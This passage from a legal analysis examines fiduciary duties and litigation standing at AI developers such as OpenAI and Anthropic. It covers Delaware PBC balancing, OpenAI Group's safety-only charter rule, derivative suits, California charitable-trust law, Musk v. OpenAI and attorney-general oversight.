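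### Why PBC directors rarely breach the balancing duty

Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

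The statute sets no weights for the three interests, and Fried and Reiter found that Delaware's courts have not set any either. The directors could weight the three equally, or give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. Delaware law also permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*).

Section 365 then makes the board's balancing very hard to challenge. Directors satisfy the duty if they were informed and disinterested and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Even if a board fails this test, it has not acted in bad faith or disloyally unless a director had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise, so an exculpation clause can protect the directors from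 paying damages. Directors also owe no duty under these provisions to the people affected or to those with an interest in the public benefit, so a family harmed by a model cannot sue under Section 365 because the board balanced badly.

A plaintiff probably has the best chance against a board that never balanced the competing interests. If a PBC's minutes for a year recorded only revenue forecasts, the directors would struggle to show they were informed about the public benefit. Any competent lawyer can fix this by adding the public benefit to the agenda. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, worry that a company could use the public as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that the corporate form would do little to stop it. They seem right about the legal duty, although the duty does protect a board that sincerely wants to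 forgo profit.

### OpenAI's safety-only duty

OpenAI Group's charter replaces balancing with a stricter rule on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise." On these issues, the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The company's restructuring agreements with the two attorneys general also cover these issues.

The charter also protects directors who follow the rule. According to Fried and Reiter, a director who complies with it, or helps others to comply, has fulfilled her fiduciary duty and has no liability for doing so. She is therefore protected if she delays a model to make it safer, even if investors lose billions, but not if she approves a release to please investors, because that breaks the rule.

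The rule's effect depends largely on which issues count as safety and security. Fried and Reiter expect a broad reading, because most AI projects raise some safety question, and they think this would often leave directors free to ignore profit. Advocates for the charity fear a narrow reading. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions on which profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying. The coalition noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. Delaware News (2025), in the state's official summary, describes the rule as covering the enterprise "and its technology", which clarifies the scope a little. But if directors class the amount of computing power reserved for safety research as a budget question, they can still balance the mission against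 profit when deciding it.

Directors do not automatically satisfy their duty by releasing a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release even if the model meets those thresholds. A committee member who thinks a threshold is too lax therefore cannot defend allowing the release just by pointing out that the model met it.

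Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. As Foundation directors, they owe duties to the public beneficiaries and must always further the mission, but as company directors they may consider profit in decisions outside safety and security. The memorandum requires annual training for these directors to ensure that they are loyal to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the directors how to put the charity's mission ahead of the company's investors.

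### One release under three duties

Suppose a developer has built a model that finds flaws in the software that runs power grids, and no law forbids releasing it. The developer's staff estimate that if the company releases the model now, criminals have a 2% chance of using it to cause a blackout that costs the public $50 billion. If the company waits three months while grid operators fix the flaws, the chance falls to 0.2%. Waiting would cost investors $2 billion in profit.

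Waiting reduces the expected damage by $900 million, which is 1.8% of $50 billion. The directors of an ordinary corporation would count this reduction only as far as it affected the company. If they expected lawsuits to make the company pay a tenth of any damage, waiting would save it $90 million and cost it $2 billion, so they would probably release the model.

In a PBC, the damage to the public counts in full, and here it arguably counts twice, once as harm to the people affected and once as harm to the public benefit. If the directors weighted the three interests equally, releasing would score $667 million and waiting $600 million, so they would narrowly favour release. If they gave the stockholders' interest 20% and the other two 40% each, releasing would score $400 million and waiting $720 million, so they would wait. Directors do not really calculate like this, but the example shows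 how little the duty constrains them, since both sets of weights are lawful and they lead to opposite decisions.

Under OpenAI Group's rule, the directors cannot take the $2 billion into account, so they should wait unless they have a mission-related reason to release the model now.

| | Ordinary corporation | PBC | OpenAI Group, on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can directors count the $2 billion? | Yes | Yes, and they choose its weight | No |
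| They release, and the blackout happens | Protected if informed, disinterested and in good faith | Protected if informed, disinterested and not irrational | Exposed if they did it for investors' sake |
| They wait, and investors lose $2 billion | Protected if they thought it served the company in the long run | Protected on the same terms as a release | Expressly protected by the charter |

### When the purpose is itself safety

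The safety-only duty solves one of the plaintiff's problems. When an ordinary company lawfully releases a dangerous model, the release usually counts as only a business risk. But when the corporation's purpose is that AI should benefit humanity, a model that causes a blackout harming a million people also harms that purpose, even if nobody sues or fines the corporation. Directors who knowingly released the model against that purpose would be disloyal even if they broke no outside law.

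Harm to a mission is hard to value in money. A court could value the Lemington Home's unbilled Medicare claims, but it could hardly calculate how much a blackout had harmed an AI developer's mission. The realistic remedies would be orders to withdraw a model, repeat a decision properly or remove a director.

The mission is also vague. OpenAI Group promises in its charter that AGI will benefit all of humanity, but does not explain what counts as a benefit, over what period, or how much risk is acceptable. Fortune (2026) reports that the charity changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentions safety. A director could still argue convincingly that AI that kills people does not benefit humanity, but leaving out safety makes it easier to argue that a large benefit to many people outweighs a small chance of disaster.

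In the power-grid example, the directors could defend releasing the model by saying that it would help defenders find the flaws first, or that a less careful rival would release something similar within weeks. They could add that revenue from the model pays for safety research. That last argument should worry anyone relying on the rule, because the charter bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests but does not clearly bar them from considering money as a means to the mission. If the directors chose to wait, they could cite the staff's estimate. A judge who followed *Oberly* would probably accept either explanation from directors who believed it.

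A plaintiff therefore needs evidence of the directors' actual reasons. A message in which one director urged release because the share price was falling would be unremarkable in an ordinary company, but it would be very useful here because the charter forbids that reason outright. Directors who know this will presumably take care to discuss such decisions in terms of the mission.

More precise commitments would help. Dorff and Whitmer wanted OpenAI Group's charter to explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and benefit everyone. In a separate document, the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and assist it. The restructuring agreements require the company to use that document's principles to carry out its mission. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is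 not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

### Whether charity directors would have to pay

Nonstock corporations can also use Delaware's exculpation statute, so a charity's certificate of incorporation can protect its directors from damages for carelessness on much the same terms as a company's. OpenAI Group's certificate contains an exculpation clause, according to Fried and Reiter.

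Directors of charities may have a further defence if they are unpaid. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects a nonprofit's volunteers, including its directors, from liability for harm they cause through ordinary negligence. It does not cover gross negligence, recklessness, or a conscious and flagrant indifference to the safety of the person harmed. To qualify, a volunteer may be reimbursed for expenses but may not be paid, or receive more than $500 a year in other things of value in place of pay.

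This defence is much less useful against a claim that directors failed the charity itself. The Act does not affect suits that the charity or a government body brings against a volunteer. Delaware's own statute for unpaid volunteers does cover suits on the charity's behalf, but it also excludes gross negligence. Delaware directors are generally liable only for gross negligence or worse, so the statute mainly protects them for conduct that would not have made them liable anyway. California's protections for unpaid directors do not apply when the attorney general sues.

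A Foundation director who accepts an ordinary director's fee for her charity work is not a volunteer under these statutes. Her status is less clear if she serves the Foundation without pay but collects fees or stock from OpenAI Group for sitting on its board. She could argue that the company pays her for a different job. A plaintiff would reply that the two boards are nearly identical and that the payment is for both. Volunteer statutes make most sense for someone like a retired accountant who keeps a food bank's books, and a court might be reluctant to extend them to someone who earns a large income from the business her charity controls.

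### Whether insulated boards do too much or too little

If the law rarely punishes directors for serving their company's purpose badly, their behaviour depends on other pressures. Legal scholars disagree about what happens when investors also have little power over the board.

Fried and Reiter call such directors self-appointed mission guardians. A company can pay directors to raise profits because it can measure profits, but nobody can write a sensible bonus for benefiting humanity. Guardians therefore have no financial reason to do the job well, and nobody can replace them. This is why Fried and Reiter fear overreach as well as timidity, and emphasize Ben & Jerry's and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

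Altman's dismissal produced evidence for Fried and Reiter's view. When an OpenAI executive told the board that its duty could not be to let the company die, one director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." The director was right under charity law. OpenAI had also warned its investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", so it is harder to feel that the board wronged them. Fried and Reiter's stronger complaint is that the board may have left OpenAI less safe.

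*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reads the same events as proof that commercial pressure prevails. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for public companies shedding their social commitments because directors fear takeovers and believe they must maximise shareholder value. The chapter argues that AI developers guarded against shareholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", meaning irreplaceable employees and suppliers who hold equity. Between two sales of employees' shares, OpenAI's valuation had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' stock and considered valuing it at zero. Many of the staff who threatened to leave stood to lose a great deal of money, though they may also have admired Altman. Microsoft was also an investor, and it supplied the computing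 power without which, Altman once said, OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed.

Later events mostly favour this second view. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits in 2025. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain warns could bias its safety committee towards speed. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one. Ben & Jerry's was Fried and Reiter's clearest case of directors nobody could remove, but in December 2025 its new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The owner has prevailed so far, though the former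 directors are challenging the changes in court.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, and OpenAI decided to slow its training in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Neither step amounts to overreach or suggests that the board has wholly surrendered. The slowdown is weak evidence about the board, though, because public alarm could have led almost any directors to do the same.

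Experience elsewhere suggests that insulation need not end badly. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that companies owned by foundations, which are common in Denmark, generally perform as well financially as their rivals, often with somewhat less risk. Their social performance also looks fairly good, though there is less evidence on it. Fried and Reiter reply that foundations such as the one behind the drug maker Novo Nordisk depend on their companies' profits to fund their work, so they want much the same thing as other investors. This objection seems fair, because we can learn little from foundations that want dividends about how a company would perform under one whose mission may require it to refuse them.

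The two sides barely disagree about OpenAI's near future. Fried and Reiter doubt that its directors will overreach again soon. The new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently, and holding back OpenAI's models would protect the public less than it once might have, because rivals have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The directors also decide how the Foundation spends its money, and a more profitable company gives them more to spend. Fried and Reiter concede that these directors may well be tempted to put profit or growth first. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss, but their warning about overreach is still useful to anyone who would respond to drift simply by insulating boards further.

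Fried and Reiter disagree more with the Harvard chapter about the remedy. They expect future companies to copy the "kill switch" they described at Anthropic, which would discourage overreach but make drift more likely. The Harvard chapter instead proposes changing what employees gain from a risky release, for instance by giving them more shares if the company avoids AI accidents over several years. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that some harms would appear long after the shares had been paid out. Employees whose pay depends on a clean record might also be slower to report an accident.

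## Who can sue a board that has no shareholders

A court can enforce directors' duties, however strictly it reads them, only if someone with standing sues. Standing is the legal right to bring the claim. An ordinary company may have thousands of shareholders who qualify. At the OpenAI Foundation, only its own directors, the attorneys general of two states and perhaps a few donors do. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's stock, which makes a shareholder suit over safety possible there, but not necessarily likely.

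### Why a shareholder can sue for the company

Directors normally decide whether a company sues, so a company harmed by its directors would depend on them to sue themselves. Courts invented the derivative suit to deal with this problem. A shareholder can bring one because she bears part of the loss through her shares.

A shareholder who sues directors on a Delaware company's behalf must have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong, and she generally has to keep it until the case ends. She must also ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile. Under a test that Delaware's Supreme Court adopted in 2021, in a case about Facebook, the judge considers the directors one at a time. A director is disqualified from considering the request if he gained personally from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from somebody who gained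 from it or faces such liability. If at least half of the board is disqualified, asking would be futile and the suit can proceed. Anthropic's board has seven seats and its trustees fill four of them, so with a full board a shareholder would have to disqualify four directors, including at least one whom the trustees chose.

A shareholder who asks the board to sue cannot then argue that asking was futile, and courts usually treat the board's refusal as a business judgment. Even if her suit survives this stage, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate, and the committee can ask the judge to dismiss it.

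Shareholders rarely pay for these lawsuits themselves. Their lawyers work for a share of what the company recovers. In Delaware, that share is often 10–15% if the case settles early and up to a third after a trial. At 10–15%, a settlement the size of Boeing's $237.5 million would earn the lawyers about $24–36 million. Law firms therefore have a reason to look for neglectful boards, even when the client owns only a few shares.

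Shareholders can also demand company records before they sue, under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some credible evidence of it, though not proof. Until March 2025, a judge could order a company to hand over emails if its formal records did not contain the information she needed. The legislature then narrowed the right to a list of mostly formal records, including the charter, board and committee minutes, financial statements, and materials given to the board "in connection with" actions it took. A company that kept no minutes may have to produce an equivalent. To get anything else, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential.

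The new wording makes it harder to get evidence for a lawsuit over safety. Plaintiffs normally could not obtain an engineer's Slack message about a dangerous model. They might also be unable to obtain a warning that the directors read but did not act on, because it is not obviously connected with any action. The minutes might still mention the warning if whoever wrote them thought it worth recording.

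### What is missing at a charity without members

At a charity without members, nobody has the right to bring a derivative suit. Nobody outside the board can use section 220 to inspect the charity's records either, because at a nonstock corporation that right belongs to members. Anyone can read the charity's annual tax return, but the return covers things like salaries and grants, not what a safety committee heard about a model.

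Lawyers also lose most of their incentive to sue. If the directors damaged the charity's mission without losing it any money, there is no recovery for a law firm to take a share of. California courts can order the other side to pay the legal fees of a private plaintiff who enforces an important public right, but only if the plaintiff wins, and the firm still has to find a client with standing.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group does little to help outsiders sue. In Delaware, the shareholders of a parent company can sometimes sue on behalf of its subsidiary. The Foundation has no shareholders, so only the Foundation, acting through its directors, can use its rights as a shareholder of OpenAI Group.

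### Directors, officers and members

California has unusually clear rules about who can sue a charity's directors. Directors who divert a charity's assets from their purpose commit a "breach of charitable trust". *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), a California Supreme Court judgment, sets out three sections of the state's Corporations Code that let people sue.

| Claim | Who can bring it |
|---|---|
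| Breach of charitable trust (section 5142) | The charity, or a member in its name; an officer; a director; a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets; the attorney general, or somebody the attorney general authorises |
| Self-dealing by directors (section 5233) | The charity, or a member in its name; an officer; a director; the attorney general, or somebody the attorney general authorises |
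| Removal of a director (section 5223) | A director; a large enough group of members, never more than 20; the attorney general |

Members face conditions much like those for shareholders. A member who sues in the charity's name must have been a member at the time of the alleged wrong, and must either ask the board to act or explain why she did not. Directors and officers do not have to meet these conditions. Only the charity's own officers qualify, so the head of safety at OpenAI Group could not sue under section 5142 unless that person also held an office at the Foundation.

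A director is best placed to know what the board knew, but her colleagues can retaliate if she sues. Debra Turner sat on the five-member board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a California charity named after her late partner. Prebys had cut his son out of his estate plan, and the son was preparing to contest it. Turner alone opposed settling with him. The settlement cost $15 million in payments and taxes, most of which would otherwise have gone to the charity. In May 2017 she sued the other four directors. That November they nominated and seconded one another for re-election, nobody nominated Turner, and she lost her seat.

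Two lower courts held that the director lost her right to sue when she lost her board seat, as a shareholder in California generally does when she sells her shares. In August 2023 the California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a director has to be in office when she files the suit, but not until it ends. Chief Justice Guerrero reasoned that otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end the case by removing their accuser, and few directors would dare to sue.

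This rule matters a great deal on a board that elects itself, because a dissenting director depends on her opponents to keep her seat. But it protects only a director who sues before leaving the board. The OpenAI directors who resigned after dismissing Altman in 2023 had not sued while in office, so *Turner* would not have given them standing afterward. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and has no vote on the company's board, might find it easier than most of his colleagues to bring such a suit. He would still be suing people he works with every month, and he might prefer to use the committee's power to halt a release.

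Delaware law is less helpful to directors. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to let a director of an ordinary company bring a derivative suit as a director, partly because the company's shareholders could bring it themselves. A director of a memberless charity could argue that her charity has no comparable group who could sue. That argument seems good, but accepting it would probably require the court to extend the law. Some Delaware charities name their directors as their only members, and a director of one of these might sue as a member. She would then risk losing her standing if she lost her seat, a problem *Turner* solved in California. While in office, a director can inspect the charity's records for purposes related to her position.

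### Outsiders with a special interest or official permission

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority, and accepted that other people with a "sufficient special interest" might also sue. Delaware also leaves most enforcement to its attorney general, but sometimes lets people with a special interest sue.

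People with a special interest in a charity are usually a small, identifiable group with more at stake than the public at large. The residents of a charitable nursing home might qualify. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so nobody has a special interest merely by being one of its beneficiaries. Fewer people can sue to enforce a charity's purpose when that purpose is broad.

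A private person can also ask California's attorney general for permission to sue as a "relator". This could suit an advocacy group that has expertise and money but no standing. But the attorney general can refuse permission, and keeps control over the case if it goes ahead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also sue a charity's directors directly, without having a stake in the charity or having donated to it.

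Attorneys general need help overseeing charities, as California's attorney general told the court in *Turner*. The state had more than 110,000 registered charities with assets of over $850 billion, and no official could know what a director knows about each of them. OpenAI attracts far more official attention than most charities, but officials may still lack access to the signs of a careless safety decision, which may exist only in a committee's discussions.

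### A Delaware charity in California

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation that has built up its assets and done most of its work in California. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, such as how its directors are elected and what duties they owe. If Delaware law also decides who can sue, the Foundation's directors cannot rely on section 5142 or *Turner*.

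OpenAI made this argument against Elon Musk, and the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected it. In a footnote to her January 2026 order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, she held that section 5142 applied. She wrote that another state's law can govern if that state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the dispute. OpenAI had its main office in California, had gathered its charitable assets there and had allegedly broken its duties there.

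Other courts need not follow a federal trial judge's reading of California law, and Delaware's are especially unlikely to. In 2005 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply a California statute that would have given some shareholders of a Delaware company an extra vote on a merger. Gonzalez Rogers also considered only section 5142. A judge might accept her reasoning in a dispute about charitable assets but hesitate to remove a Delaware charity's director under section 5223, because board membership is among a charity's most internal matters. A director who wanted to sue over a safety decision would therefore be wise to file in California and, if she plausibly could, describe the decision as a misuse of the charity's assets.

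### Musk v. OpenAI

California's list does not name donors, and Musk's suit is the most thorough test so far of whether they can hold OpenAI to its purpose. Musk helped found the charity in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, including $12.7 million for its offices. He left its board in 2018 and later founded xAI, a competitor. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust requiring OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and to be open source, meaning that it would share its technology publicly. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit he gave them), and accused Microsoft of knowingly helping.

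Musk first asked for an order to stop OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit company. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because whether his gifts had created a trust "remains a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction. She indicated that if there was a trust, she would be inclined to block the conversion. Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert.

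In January 2026 OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing even if a trust existed. Under an influential 1959 summary of trust law, a donor who creates a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition allows such suits. Gonzalez Rogers held that California's courts follow the newer version. She also relied on a 2005 case in which a California appeals court allowed a donor's suit to proceed. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart surgery at UCLA and sued when the university failed to appoint a qualified professor.

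OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up his right to sue because he had donated most of the money through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at institutions such as Vanguard and Fidelity, which legally own the money and usually follow the donor's advice about where to send it. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up control. The judge rejected the argument because it would have made a large share of charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

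She left several factual disputes for trial, including whether Musk had relied on the founders' assurances, when he had discovered the alleged wrong, what Microsoft had known, and whether he had attached his two terms to the money. The terms mattered because a gift can create a trust only if it is made for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes, though the specific purpose may match what the charity already does. Most donors give without such conditions or correspondence, so they would struggle to prove a trust.

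The suit also brought out records that no outsider could otherwise have demanded, including a 2017 entry in Brockman's private files that said "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk. Parties to a lawsuit can obtain far more records than a shareholder can under section 220, so standing to sue partly makes up for the lack of shareholder inspection rights.

The trial took three weeks in the spring of 2026. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported beforehand that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had limited the jury to an advisory role and would decide the financial issues herself. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle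 with Elon Musk* (2026). She adopted the finding in a written order on 20 May.

The time limits depended on when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk said he understood what was happening only in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. But he had testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017, and Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit business in 2018.

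Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that Musk's claims were filed too late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. So they never considered whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. "We haven't reached those substantive issues yet," Shubha Ghosh said in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, and he was not sure any court would ever reach them.

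Musk has said he will appeal, but he would usually have to wait until the whole case ends, and his antitrust claims are still pending. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment so that he could appeal sooner. According to Mondaq, which follows the case into August 2026, she had not ruled on this request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute. A settlement could prevent any higher court from reviewing her rulings on donors' standing. If an appeal goes ahead, Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that the jury's finding will technically have "no standing" with the higher court.

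Musk's case against OpenAI is only slightly helpful to a donor who wants to sue over safety. Musk got to trial as a founder who had given $38 million, had years of emails and could afford the litigation. The terms he alleged for his gifts concerned OpenAI's structure and openness, not how carefully it tested its models. A new donor could make a gift on the written condition that the OpenAI Foundation follow a particular safety practice, but the Foundation is rich enough to decline the money. Time limits should be less of a problem, because a model release happens on a particular day, whereas OpenAI changed its structure over several years, which made it hard to say when Musk should have sued.

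### Suits over a PBC's balancing

Delaware restricts which shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit against the public interest. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. They must also meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit.

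OpenAI Group is not listed, so the 2% rule applies. The Foundation qualifies with its 26%, and so does Microsoft with a similar stake. Anyone else must hold 2% alone or together with other shareholders. Even at the roughly $500 billion at which investors valued the company in October 2025, a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion.

The threshold may not cover every suit over safety. Section 367 applies to suits that enforce the balancing duty, but under OpenAI Group's charter, directors must not balance at all on safety and security. A small shareholder could argue that she does not need to own 2% of the shares because she is enforcing the charter's safety rule or bringing an ordinary oversight claim. The directors would reply that the charter only adjusts the balancing duty and that she is trying to avoid the threshold. Her reading fits the words of the statute better, but it appears untested.

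Anthropic's listing on 19 November greatly reduced the stake that plaintiffs need to sue. At the offer price of $83 a share, its outstanding stock was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Before the listing, plaintiffs would have needed 2% of that stock, worth about $22 billion at the offer price. Now they need $2 million, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50. Forty investors with $50,000 each could qualify together. But an investor who first bought shares in the offering cannot bring a derivative suit over a model that Anthropic released in October, because she did not own stock then.

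The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably cannot meet this threshold alone, because it holds a single share that does not trade. This hardly matters while the trustees can replace a majority of the directors. It is less clear who could sue the trustees for neglecting their own job. Three lawyers who described the trust in 2023 wrote that Anthropic could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. If those terms survived the listing, the trustees can be sued mostly by the company they are supposed to watch and by its investors.

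### Who would want to sue

Few of those who can sue would want to do so over lax safety. Nearly all of OpenAI Group's directors also run the Foundation, so they would be suing themselves. If they changed their minds about a release, they could reverse it without a lawsuit. Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models and loses money when a release is delayed. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, and both have commercial reasons to want Anthropic's models quickly, although Google also competes with Anthropic.

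Many current and former employees own stock and know what happened. Some clearly care about the mission, since twelve former OpenAI employees asked Gonzalez Rogers in 2025 to hear them in support of Musk's position. But employees would struggle to assemble 2% of OpenAI Group. At Anthropic, a few well-paid engineers could together pass the $2 million threshold, but they would be suing their employer, or a company whose reference they might soon need.

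Public pension funds look like more promising plaintiffs. They sued Boeing's directors, they can afford to hold $2 million of Anthropic stock, and they own shares in most large companies. If an Anthropic model helped criminals rob banks, a pension fund might lose more on its bank shares than it gained from the model's release. But funds have usually sued after a scandal, when the share price has fallen and lawyers have already offered their services. They might also prefer a securities fraud suit if the company misled investors, because investors keep any damages from such a suit.

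An advocacy group could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock in advance and hold it in case the directors neglect safety. The money would be invested rather than spent, though the group would lose some of it if the share price fell. The directors would probably say that an activist with so small a stake could not fairly represent the company. That objection is weaker than usual in a public benefit corporation, since the plaintiff would be asking directors to take the company's stated purpose seriously. But investors who think Anthropic is too cautious can meet the same threshold, and the balancing test protects directors from both kinds of plaintiff.

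Rivals can have both the money and the motive to sue, as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI showed. OpenAI's lead lawyer called it an attempt to sabotage a competitor. A suit brought for selfish reasons can still be right, but a developer's rival is poorly suited to policing its safety decisions, especially if the rival would gain from any delay.

### What a plaintiff could win

Damages are the least useful remedy for safety. A successful claim against the Foundation's board would move money from a few directors to the Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Delaware generally forbids a corporation to reimburse directors for a judgment in a derivative suit but allows it to buy them insurance, so an insurer often pays. Directors may worry more about years of litigation and a damaged reputation than about the money.

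Under section 5142, a court can forbid or correct a breach of charitable trust, for instance by ordering the company to test a model again before release. But a court may not act quickly enough to stop a release. Judge Gonzalez Rogers took about three months to rule on Musk's first request for an injunction, and a developer can release a model within weeks of finishing its tests. A plaintiff who learned about a dangerous release in advance would need emergency relief, and would have to persuade a judge that the case was likely to succeed before most of the evidence was available. After the release, section 5142 also limits a court's power to cancel contracts with customers who paid in good faith.

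Removing directors has the most lasting effect. A California court can remove a charity's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and can temporarily bar him from re-election. Removal is much harder in Delaware. The director must first have been convicted of a crime or judged disloyal by a court. The plaintiff must then show in another suit that the director acted in bad faith and that keeping him would irreparably harm the corporation.

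Removing a director also works less well when the board elects itself. A company's shareholders can replace a director they remove with somebody more careful. At the Foundation, the remaining directors would normally fill the seat, and they may have voted for the same release. A plaintiff who wanted a different board would therefore have to remove most of the directors at once or persuade the judge to control who replaced them.

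## Supervision by state attorneys general

If a charity's directors neglect its purpose and nobody inside the charity will sue them, a state attorney general is responsible for doing so. Attorneys general are their states' chief lawyers, and voters in California and Delaware elect theirs every four years. Their work ranges from consumer fraud to defending the state in court, so charities get only a little of their attention. The OpenAI Foundation's directors answer to Rob Bonta of California, where the charity has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated.

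### Powers over charities

The attorney general's role in supervising charities comes from English trust law. The beneficiaries of a private trust, such as someone's grandchildren, can complain themselves, but no single beneficiary can speak for everyone a trust for the poor is meant to help, so the Crown's attorney general sued on their behalf. American states kept this arrangement and extended it to charitable corporations. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Attorney General Jennings as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

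An attorney general can obtain far more information than a shareholder can. California's attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes without first having evidence of wrongdoing, and can order people connected with the charity to testify under oath or hand over documents. Those documents can include an engineer's messages about a dangerous model, whereas a shareholder using Delaware's inspection statute gets mainly minutes and board papers. Delaware's attorney general has a similarly broad power to subpoena witnesses and evidence.

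Both officials can sue a charity's directors and ask a court to order repayment or a change of conduct. Their power to seek a director's removal is less clear. California's removal statute allows the attorney general to sue, but a court might not apply it to a Delaware corporation. Delaware's statute provides for suits by the corporation or its stockholders, so Jennings would probably have to rely on the Court of Chancery's traditional authority over charities.

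That authority can be considerable. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware charity, owned the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft. Howard Hughes, its only trustee, died in 1976 without a clear successor. Delaware's attorney general went to court, and in 1984 the Court of Chancery appointed eight trustees, who sold the company to General Motors the following year for about $5 billion. This is probably the closest precedent for rebuilding the board of a charity that controls a technology company, although the court did not have to remove anyone because Hughes's death had left the board empty.

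Delaware's attorney general can also ask the court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers. Revoking the charter of OpenAI's nonprofit would be a poor way to protect its mission, since it would dissolve the one body in the structure that has no duty to investors. The court would then have to find another charity to control the company.

Neither attorney general has a general power to approve or veto a charity's reorganisation, though California's must consent to some hospital sales. They can threaten to sue, and in 2025 that was enough. OpenAI had proposed ending the charity's oversight of the business, but dropped the idea after both offices intervened. OpenAI's investors wanted the matter settled, and SoftBank could have cut its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The attorneys general had the most leverage while OpenAI needed their cooperation,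 and they have since lost that advantage.

OpenAI has also preserved its ability to contest California's authority. Its May 2025 letter to Bonta's office refers to the "purported inapplicability of the internal affairs doctrine", the rule that would apply Delaware law to most questions about the Foundation's board (OpenAI, 2025).

### New York against the National Rifle Association

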